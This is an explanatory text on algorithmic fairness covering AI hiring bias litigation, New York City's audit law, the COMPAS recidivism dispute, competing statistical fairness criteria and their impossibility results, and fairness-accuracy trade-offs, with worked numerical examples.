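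A recruiter who makes the final decision may not correct the software's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés using simulated AI that preferred one race. Even when the bias was moderate, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The hiring decisions were hypothetical, but the result is a reason to test the recruiter and the software together.

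### Mobley v. Workday

The main legal test of a hiring product in the United States is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software employers use to receive and sort applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Some rejections allegedly came within hours.

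Mobley and the other plaintiffs allege that the tools disproportionately harm applicants who are Black, female, over 40 or disabled. They say Workday trains its software on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce past bias. Workday disputes this. The plaintiffs also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could have indicated his race. Karvonen and Marks used Morehouse as one of their signals and found that language models responded to it by favouring the applicant. Their result shows that software can pick up race from a college, but not whether Workday's software does so or which applicants it would favour.

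The court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claim, which requires no proof of intent, continue. In June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. Citing a Workday witness, they said employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024. That figure indicates the possible scale, but it isn't a count of the applications the disputed tools scored.

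Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications, not protected traits. In court papers filed on 10 November, it called itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that the case concerns three different features, that two companies built them using different data, and that each employer can configure them or leave them off. These differences are a serious obstacle to a single class action, because a feature that harms Black applicants at one employer might not at another.

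Workday also argues that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is limited evidence, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whether or not the employer used the feature. A useful comparison needs selection rates for all applicants, broken down by group, with and without each feature.

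A separate part of the case concerns age discrimination. More than 15,000 people have joined it, and Workday has asked the court to break up the group. The court will hear arguments on both requests on 9 March 2027. Nobody has proved that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### New York City's audit law

Audits required by New York City's Local Law 144 could supply some of the missing figures. Since July 2023, an employer that uses software to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants who live in the city. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation.

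The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. If the software simply accepts or rejects people, this is the same ratio as in the four-fifths rule. If it gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants:

impact ratio = share of the group above the median ÷ highest such share for any group.

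Suppose a tool scores 1,000 applicants. The figures are invented.

| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Share above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 600 | 330 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 150 | 75 | 50% | 0.91 |
| Black | 250 | 95 | 38% | 0.69 |

The ratio for Black applicants is 38% ÷ 55%, or 0.69, which is below the four-fifths mark. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish this figure and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

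The median can also be a poor guide to outcomes at the employer's real threshold. Suppose the employer interviews only the 100 people with the highest scores, and these include 75 white, 15 Asian and 10 Black applicants. The selection rate is 12.5% for white applicants and 4% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.32, but the published audit would still show 0.69.

An impact ratio compares groups of real applicants, so it reflects the differences in education and experience that a matched test leaves out. It therefore can't show whether the software responded to race or to something else that differs between the groups. A reviewer needs both the ratio and the matched test, along with evidence that whatever the software rewards matters for the job.

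Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may still be complying with the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough to be covered, and outsiders can't see how they use it. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may treat groups similarly, or employers with worse results may have decided the law did not apply to them.

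The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

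## Choosing a fairness criterion: the COMPAS dispute

Testing by group produces several measures, and a system can look fair on one and unfair on another. A designer therefore has to decide which measure should be equal across groups. The most detailed argument about this choice concerns COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants.

### What COMPAS predicts

COMPAS estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. Northpointe, which developed it, renamed itself equivant in 2017. Courts across the United States have used the score to help decide on pretrial release, sentencing and parole, as the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) notes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*.

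The questionnaire has 137 questions on subjects such as past arrests, housing, drug use and crime among friends and family. None is about race. Defendants answer some of them, and the other answers come from criminal records. The formula for the risk score is secret, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the questions concern what help a person needs and play no part in the score.

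The main score predicts whether the person will commit a new offence within two years. It runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

### ProPublica's findings and Northpointe's reply

In May 2016, *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains the method. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release.

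ProPublica then matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth. A check of 400 cases found errors in 3.75% of them. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. It had two years of records for 7,214 people and treated any score above "low" as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
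|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

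Northpointe replied that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates of reoffending between Black and white defendants, and that flagged defendants of both races were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica's own figures support the second point, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also close to calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

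ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* said its analysis had accounted for base rates. After adjustment for age, sex, criminal history and whether the person later reoffended, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because defendants matched on whether they reoffended may still have had different risks of reoffending. The adjustment also left out most of what the questionnaire covers.

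ProPublica's other argument used likelihood ratios, which measure how much a flag changes the odds that someone will reoffend. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but its own table shows the opposite. The odds after a flag also depend on the odds before it:

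white defendants: 0.65 × 2.23 = 1.45, a probability of 59%;

Black defendants: 1.06 × 1.61 = 1.70, a probability of 63%.

The ratios do show that a flag was less informative about Black defendants, which is a fair criticism of the tool.

### Why both descriptions can be true

ProPublica started with people who did not reoffend and counted how many had been flagged. Northpointe started with people who had been flagged and counted how many reoffended. An equation connects the two counts. Of N people, pN reoffend, where p is the base rate, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

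FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% for both group A and group B, but 50% of group A reoffends and 40% of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 600 |
| Reoffend | 300 | 240 |
| Correctly flagged | 195 | 156 |
| Wrongly flagged | 130 | 104 |
| Do not reoffend | 300 | 360 |
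| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Group A has more correct flags, and since 40% of flags are wrong in each group, it also has more wrong ones. It has fewer people who do not reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged. The gap of 14 percentage points appears even though the tool meets Northpointe's standard exactly and misses the same share of reoffenders in each group.

### What the impossibility results prove

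*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that if two groups have different base rates and a tool has the same positive predictive value in both, its false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal. Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated in the Broward County data and had similar positive predictive values for both races at any threshold from 4 upwards, so some gap in its error rates was unavoidable.

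Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, the average score of people who reoffend is the same across groups, and the average score of people who do not reoffend is also the same across groups.

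The reason these conflict takes only a few lines of algebra. Let a be the average score of people who reoffend and b the average score of people who do not. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

p = pa + (1 − p)b, or p(1 − a) = (1 − p)b.

If a and b are the same for two groups with different values of p, both equations can hold only when a = 1 and b = 0. This would be perfect prediction, with everyone who will reoffend scoring 1 and everyone else scoring 0.

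The other exception is equal base rates. A tool can then meet all three conditions, for example by giving everyone the same score, though a useful tool may still fail to meet them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. A tool that gives only yes-or-no answers can also avoid the conflict if it never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is then zero in every group, however many people it misses.

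None of this depends on using a computer. A judge who estimated risk by intuition would face the same conflict.

### The argument for calibration

Calibration matters most to the person reading the score. Suppose a score of 7 meant a 60% chance of reoffending for white defendants and a 45% chance for Black defendants. A judge who treated a 7 as the same risk for both groups would overestimate the danger from Black defendants, and a judge who knew of the difference would have a reason to take race into account.

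Hedden argues that calibration is the only one of the common statistical criteria that fairness might require. He imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then sending people at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. For simplicity, he assumes the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

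| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads | 12 people at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 people at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

The algorithm uses the best possible evidence and ignores which room people are in, so it seems perfectly fair. Yet every measure except the base rate differs between the rooms. The algorithm makes more errors in Room B because the coins there have a chance of heads closer to one half and are harder to predict. If this algorithm is fair, unequal error rates alone do not make an algorithm unfair.

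Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, accepts the logic of Hedden's coin example but denies that it applies to most real systems. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a risk score estimates one person's future from what other people did, a practice that needs its own justification and may need its own fairness conditions. Hedden's second version of the example randomly assigns people to rooms, whatever their features, including features produced by injustice. But it still assumes that the score gives each person's true probability, and people are not assigned to races at random. Hedden acknowledges that race affects both people's features and their behaviour, and that a gap in error rates can be evidence of unfairness. His argument refutes the claim that every fair system must have equal error rates, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair.

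Another objection is that calibrated scores may not mean the same thing for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that each person belongs to many groups, and a score calibrated for some of them will usually be miscalibrated for others. In Broward County, for example, 61.2% of the men COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of the women did. A judge could not rely on a Black woman's score just because it was calibrated by race, since it probably overstated her risk as a woman. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

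Hu shows that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, because for any other predictor one could define a group consisting entirely of its mistakes. This standard is too strict to use in practice, since nobody can identify such a group in advance. But a designer can check calibration by sex, by age and by their combinations with race. A designer who has checked only race should not claim that a score means the same for everyone.

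A bad score can also easily be calibrated. Suppose a court detains anyone whose risk score is above 35%, and that half of one group has a 20% risk of reoffending and the other half a 60% risk. A score based only on neighbourhood might give everyone in the group 40%. That score is calibrated, because 40% of the group will reoffend, but the court would detain the whole group, including the half whose risk is only 20%. A designer could deliberately score one racial group this way while scoring the other in detail, and a calibration test would not reveal it.

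### The argument for equal error rates

People who would not have reoffended have good reason to object if a court is twice as likely to flag them when they are Black. Chouldechova works out what the difference could cost them. If a court gives flagged defendants the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest, then among people who would not reoffend, the average extra sentence for Black defendants is

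(longest − shortest) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants).

If defendants rated high risk served 18 months and those rated low risk served 6, ProPublica's error rates imply that Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average (12 × 0.214) than white defendants who do not. Black defendants who do reoffend would also serve about 2.4 months more on average than white defendants who do, because COMPAS wrongly rates a smaller share of them low risk. The gap in false positive rates remained even among defendants with few or no prior offences.

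Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration concerns what to believe about someone, whereas error rates bear on how to treat them, which is usually what fairness is about. In her example, a mother found a bat in her house, and the doctor thought it very unlikely that her baby had rabies but recommended treatment because untreated rabies is fatal. The decision depended on how harmful a mistake would be as well as on the probability of infection.

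Hellman therefore recommends comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives. With the rates in ProPublica's table, the ratio is 45 ÷ 28, or 1.6, for Black defendants and 23 ÷ 48, or 0.5, for white defendants. It is as if the court were much more willing to wrongly flag Black defendants than white ones. Hellman treats such a gap as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice, not as unfairness in itself. The coin example shows why she is right to be cautious, because the ratio there is 3 in one room and 1 in the other.

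Philosophers, including Robert Long in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), have also criticized the measure itself. One serious problem is that a false positive rate depends on who else is in the data. Suppose Broward County's police had arrested another 1,638 Black people for trivial reasons, and all of them had received low scores and not reoffended. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 23%, the same as for white defendants. Yet nobody in the original data would have been treated better, and 1,638 more people would have been arrested.

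Chouldechova calculates that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, while keeping the positive predictive value the same for both races, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the positive predictive value differ, and finds that even small differences allow much more freedom over error rates. One way to do this is to set a separate threshold for each race. But a judge would then release a Black defendant and detain a white defendant with the same score, which is hard to distinguish from disparate treatment.

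Better prediction avoids this choice, and Hellman considers it the most promising remedy. In the example with groups A and B, raising the positive predictive value to 90% and cutting the false negative rate to 10% would reduce the false positive rates to 10% and 6.7%. Their ratio would not change, but far fewer people in both groups would be wrongly flagged.

### The argument for equal selection rates

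Demographic parity would require COMPAS to flag the same share of Black and white defendants, instead of 59% and 35%. Its great advantage is that it can be measured without records of who reoffended. Every other measure in ProPublica's table relies on those records, so a biased tool can look accurate if the records are also biased.

The criterion also suits decisions that distribute opportunities, such as hiring and university admissions, especially if one group appears less qualified because of past exclusion. Chouldechova accepts it for such cases but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime, and leaves it out of her analysis.

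The main objection is that even a perfect predictor would fail the test whenever base rates differed. To equalise the rates, a court would have to detain some white defendants with lower risks than Black defendants it released, or decide on some basis other than risk. A supporter can reply that this objection assumes the recorded base rates are accurate. The reply is good if the labels are badly biased, but it does not show that the true rates are equal.

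Equal selection rates can also conceal discrimination. An employer could invite 30% of applicants from each group, but choose the best from one and pick at random from the other. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* similarly criticizes the four-fifths rule, which can flag acceptable practices and miss harmful ones. Selection rates are therefore more useful for deciding where to investigate than for judging whether a practice is discriminatory.

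### Problems with the data

COMPAS is meant to predict crime, but ProPublica and Northpointe both used arrests to measure reoffending. American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people recorded as not reoffending almost certainly did. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, policing accounts for part of the difference in recorded reoffending rates.

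Suppose white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants, so that arrest records missed 296 white reoffenders. Suppose also that COMPAS flagged those 296 at the same rate as other white defendants with no new arrest, and that the records for Black defendants were correct. The positive predictive value would then be 67% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants, so a flag would be stronger evidence against a white defendant. The false positive rates would stay at 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Biased arrest records could therefore undermine Northpointe's defence without changing ProPublica's main finding.

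The Supreme Court faced this problem in 1976, long before COMPAS, when Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state cited arrests for drunk driving. Justice William Brennan doubted the figures because police might arrest reckless young men while young women were "chivalrously escorted home".

Some scholars recommend predicting only arrests for violent crime, which may depend less on where police patrol. But violent crimes are rarer and harder to predict. Only 20% of people COMPAS flagged for violence were arrested for a violent crime within two years, and the false positive rate was again about twice as high for Black defendants (38%) as for white defendants (18%).

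Northpointe also objected to ProPublica's threshold, saying that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica had followed Northpointe's own guide, which said that supervision agencies took more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. Counting only high scores lowers the false positive rates to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The difference falls from 21 percentage points to 11, but the ratio rises from about two to about three.

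A more basic limitation is that ProPublica measured COMPAS scores rather than judges' decisions. Its error rates do not show how many people judges detained because of COMPAS, or whether judges would have treated Black defendants better without it.

COMPAS was also not very accurate. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked them correctly about 64% of the time in ProPublica's analysis and 68% in Northpointe's, compared with 50% for random guessing. In January 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in *Science Advances* that people without criminal justice training, given a short description of each defendant, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

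equivant replied that the study was wrong to say COMPAS used 137 inputs and had no independent sample to validate its results. The number of inputs has no bearing on how often COMPAS was right. The lack of an independent sample is a better objection, because results from one Florida county may not hold elsewhere. Still, other researchers have also found that simple formulas using age and past crimes match more complicated models on these data. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical tools generally predict better than professionals, so the findings are not a good argument for returning to judges' intuition. They are a better argument against a secret formula, since a court could use a simple one that defendants can check.

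### Choosing a criterion and defending it

No single fairness measure suits every decision, as Coleridge Initiative's *Bias and Fairness* advises. The designer has to start with what happens to the people a system flags. If a flag can lead to jail, the people most clearly wronged are those flagged who would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate deserves the most attention. Some risk scores instead direct people towards help. The federal courts' Post Conviction Risk Assessment, for example, is intended to guide efforts to reduce reoffending. If COMPAS were used only for that, the people losing out in ProPublica's table would be the white reoffenders whom COMPAS failed to flag.

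The designer then has to compare the costs of the two errors. If a wrong flag costs F and a miss costs M, flagging someone with risk r has the lower expected cost when

r > F ÷ (F + M).

The legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies that F, the harm of a wrong flag, is ten times M, the harm of a miss, so a court should act only when the predicted risk is above 91%. The maxim may be too strict here, because detention before trial is not a conviction. Estimates that Chouldechova cites for criminal risk tools put a miss at 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a wrong flag, which lowers the threshold to 28% or less, and to about 6% if the ratio is 15. Any threshold a designer chooses implies a ratio of F to M, even if the designer never states one.

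Counting errors can leave out much of the harm, because a night in jail and a month in jail both count as one false positive. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the interests of the decision-maker, and that researchers should measure how automated decisions affect people's welfare. For pretrial detention, that would mean counting how many flagged people lost jobs or homes and how many crimes detention prevented.

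When a judge weighs a score against other evidence, calibration by race, sex and their combinations seems a reasonable minimum, provided the label is sound. A large gap in error rates between groups should also prompt an investigation of the labels and inputs. If the gap remains, the court may do better to change how it treats flagged defendants, for instance by offering supervision instead of jail, than to change the score. If the labels are too biased to trust, calibration and error rates are both unreliable, and the designer should look at selection rates while trying to find a better label.

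The designer should write down the criterion and the reasons for it before seeing the results. Otherwise vendors and critics can search for whichever measure supports their case. Publishing the four counts for each group, as ProPublica did, lets anyone calculate a different criterion.

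## Does fairness make a model less accurate?

After choosing a fairness criterion, a designer has to decide how much performance to give up to meet it. Most designers measure performance by accuracy. Some researchers argue that fairness nearly always reduces accuracy. Others argue that the reduction is usually small, or that biased records make it look larger than it is. Still others think accuracy is the wrong thing to measure.

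### A programme with 100 places

Suppose a training programme has 100 places and 200 applicants, 100 each from groups A and B. A model estimates each applicant's chance of success.

| Chance of success | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 60 |

Choosing the 100 applicants with the best chances means taking 60 from group A and 40 from group B, which produces 100 × 0.7 = 70 successes on average. Equal selection rates would require taking 50 from each group. Group A would then produce an average of 50 × 0.7 = 35 successes and group B 40 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.2 = 30, for a total of 65. Each of the ten places moved from A to B lowers the expected total by 0.5, because a person with a 0.2 chance of success replaces one with a 0.7 chance.

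How many successes the programme loses depends on the fairness criterion. If it instead requires equal false negative rates, so that it turns away the same share of the people who would have succeeded in each group, it has to move only about seven places and loses about 3.5 successes.

The number of successes lost also depends on who is near the cut-off. If the last people chosen from A each had a 0.45 chance of success and the next people in line from B each had a 0.43 chance, moving ten places from A to B would reduce the expected number of successes by only 0.2.

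### The case that the cost is real

Mathematically, a fairness criterion can remove rules from a designer's options but cannot add any, so the best rule overall is at least as good as the best rule that meets the criterion.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked this out for courts that decide whom to detain before trial. Let p be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. Let d be 1 if the court detains the person and 0 if it does not. The average benefit of a rule is

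E[d × (p − c)].

Detaining someone with risk p adds p − c to the total, so the best rule detains everyone whose risk is above c and nobody else, whatever their race. If this rule already meets the fairness criterion, requiring fairness doesn't lower the total. Otherwise, a fair rule has to detain some people whose risk is below c or release some whose risk is above it, and each change lowers the total.

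To estimate the size of the loss, the researchers used records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County, the source of the COMPAS data. They trained their own risk model without using race and assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants. For each fairness criterion, they then found the safest rule that met it and compared that rule with the safest rule overall.

| Criterion | Detainees whom the safest rule would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
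|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

Out of 1,000 defendants, the court would detain 300. Detaining Black and white defendants at equal rates would mean detaining 51 lower-risk people instead of 51 higher-risk people. But the safest rule detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not later commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

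The crime figures compare each fair rule with an ideal one that no court was using, so they don't show that a fair rule would lead to more crime than judges' existing decisions. They also count people as having committed a violent crime only if they were arrested for one, and count everyone arrested for one as guilty.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, proved a more general result for cases where a designer measures unfairness with one number that compares how each group fares on average. For any level of unfairness the designer accepts, the rule that does best for the operator applies a threshold to each person's probability of the outcome, and the threshold can differ between groups. No training method can do better at that level of unfairness with the same inputs. The proof does not cover criteria that need two numbers, such as equal false positive rates and equal false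 negative rates together.

The result has an awkward legal consequence, which Wilms and Heitz illustrated with Adult, a set of US census records that researchers often use to predict who earns more than $50,000. They tested an existing algorithm that looks for models that are both accurate and fair. The algorithm had no access to the protected trait, but when it reduced the gap in selection rates to 5 percentage points, it had in effect lowered the threshold for one group and raised it for the other. A company could therefore end up applying separate standards to different groups, which a court might call disparate treatment, without telling the software who belonged to which group.

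### Biased labels can create a false cost

The proofs assume that the probabilities are right. Suppose the 60 applicants in group B with an apparent 0.2 chance of success really have a 0.7 chance, but the programme fails to record most of their successes. Choosing 50 people from each group then produces 70 real successes, as many as choosing the 100 highest scores. The records would still show 65, so a designer who trusted them would wrongly report that choosing equally from each group lost five successes.

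Fairness can even improve results. If those 60 applicants really had a 0.8 chance, the equal split would produce 71 successes and the original choice only 70. The equal split helps only because the scores are wrong, so this doesn't contradict the proofs. A designer who knew the true chances would do even better by taking all 60 and 40 people with a 0.7 chance, for 76 successes.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, complained that researchers often design fair models because they believe the labels are biased, then measure the models' accuracy against those same labels. They built synthetic data and added increasing amounts of bias to it. When they accounted for that bias when measuring accuracy, making a model fairer often made it more accurate.

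The paper's evidence is weaker than its argument. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, objected that every experiment used synthetic data. The reviewer also pointed out that the proposed method needs a second, unlabeled dataset that is already free of bias, and that it isn't obvious where a designer would get one.

The kind of bias also matters. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined the experiments and separated wrong labels from unrepresentative samples. When the sample was unrepresentative, every fairness method tested by Wick and colleagues failed except Wick and colleagues' own. In the later paper's tests, giving some training examples more weight than others corrected an unrepresentative sample but not wrong labels. A designer therefore needs to know what is wrong with the data before choosing a correction. Equal selection rates help in the training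 programme because the records understate group B's success, but they would do harm if the records overstated it.

### Four programmes where fairness cost almost nothing

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured the cost on real data from four settings in which an organisation can help only a limited number of people:

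- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of going back to jail.
- San Jose, California, wanted to inspect the apartment buildings most likely to have serious safety violations.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to help the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out.
- The fourth setting was an imagined scheme to help 1,000 school fundraising projects in the United States, based on public data from the charity DonorsChoose.

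Only the Kansas comparison was between racial groups. The others were between richer and poorer neighbourhoods, between students of normal age for their grade and those who were too old for it, and between schools with more and less poverty.

The researchers wanted each programme to have equal recall across groups. Recall here is the share of people in need whom the programme would reach, or one minus the false negative rate. Before any correction, recall in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group, keeping the total number of places the same. They chose the thresholds using one period's data and tested them on a later period, as a real programme would have to.

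The correction greatly reduced the disparities. The positive predictive value changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings. In Kansas, recall had been 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, depending on the year, but was nearly equal for the two groups after the correction. Results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the Kansas data, were less stable.

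This seems to conflict with the Broward County result, but the two studies measured different things. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime, and a court that detains 300 people catches 50 of them. If a fairness rule raises violent crime by released defendants by 9%, the number of offenders who go free rises from 50 to 54.5. The positive predictive value falls from 16.7% to 15.2%, or by only 1.5 percentage points. The same change can look large as a rise in crime and small as a fall in positive predictive value. (These figures are invented.)

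The programmes also chose a smaller share of people. The 10,000 Salvadoran students were about 3% of those in the data, while the simulated court detained 30% of defendants. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that this may explain the small loss of accuracy. Many people on either side of a high cut-off are in real need, so a small change in the thresholds can equalise recall. They expect larger losses where a programme has more places, or where the inputs predict need much better for one group than for another. They did not test these explanations.

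Their findings show that a model can sometimes be made fairer without losing much accuracy. This may not hold in hiring or lending, where American law also makes it hard to set separate thresholds by race.

### When accuracy is the wrong measure

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, found that fairness and accuracy were "almost always in tension". For each way a protected trait affects the outcome in census, credit and COMPAS data, they asked how much accuracy a model loses when it may no longer use that effect.

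Their main example is an imagined government tool trained on 2018 census data to set new employees' salaries. Sex can affect salary directly, when employers pay men and women differently for the same work, or indirectly, through education, type of work or family status. Sex and salary may also be related because both are associated with something else, such as age. Removing any of these three connections made the predictions less accurate, and removing the indirect effects reduced accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect narrowed the pay gap most for each unit of accuracy lost, and it reduced accuracy only slightly overall.

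But it's unclear why anyone should want that accuracy back. Suppose employers have equal numbers of men and women doing the same work, and pay the men $4,000 more. A model that ignores sex will predict $2,000 too little for each man and $2,000 too much for each woman. It is less accurate because it doesn't reproduce the pay gap, which is an improvement in a tool that will decide what to pay people.

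Plečko and Bareinboim also explain why other researchers find that fairness reduces accuracy little or not at all. A perfect predictor makes no errors in any group, so it meets a requirement of equal error rates. The better a model's predictions, the less accuracy it needs to lose to meet that requirement. Calibration may even improve a model by correcting scores that are too high or too low for one group. Requiring equal selection rates, however, conflicts with perfect prediction whenever base rates differ between groups.

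Judging the hospital risk score only by how well it found expensive patients would have been misleading. When its target changed from cost to illness, a reviewer using that measure would have reported that fairness had made the score less accurate, even though the programme would have been doing its job better.

Accuracy figures can also leave out rejected applicants, because a bank or employer never learns how they would have done. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) discusses this problem, known as selective labels. Researchers can give more weight to borrowers who resemble the people the bank usually rejects, but if there are very few such borrowers, the estimate becomes unstable.

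A designer could misuse this argument to make any trade-off disappear by redefining quality after seeing the results. The choice of target therefore needs its own justification, such as a hospital's stated aim of helping its sickest patients. Some trade-offs also remain under any sensible target. For example, if the records are right and a programme gives places to people who will not benefit, it helps fewer people.

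### How much correction methods cost

Most correction methods change the training data, penalise unfairness during training, or adjust the model's outputs afterwards.

*FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven health datasets, using six types of model and 11 fairness measures. The table shows some of the results. The F1 score combines positive predictive value and recall, and equals 1 for a perfect model.

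| Data | What the method changed | Accuracy before and after | F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, by sex | Training data | 0.837 → 0.714 | 0.740 → 0.539 |
| Alzheimer's disease, by sex | Training process | 0.837 → 0.828 | 0.740 → 0.749 |
| Alzheimer's disease, by sex | Outputs | 0.837 → 0.827 | 0.740 → 0.722 |
| AIDS, by race | Outputs | 0.886 → 0.844 | 0.729 → 0.636 |
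| Heart attack | Training data | 0.994 → 0.946 | 0.963 → 0.519 |

The heart attack result shows that a model can remain accurate while missing many more cases. Accuracy fell by only 4.8 percentage points, but recall fell from 96% to 36%, so the corrected model missed nearly two-thirds of cases. Accuracy stayed high because most patients did not have the outcome. The corrected model met nine of the 11 fairness measures, while the original had met four to six, depending on the type of model.

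On one set of American diabetes data, the most accurate model met all 11 fairness measures without any correction. Criscuolo and colleagues say this challenges the idea that good performance comes at the expense of fairness. But the model was right only 62% of the time, and guessing would be right about half the time because the data had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative cases. A model can treat groups alike partly because it predicts poorly for all of them.

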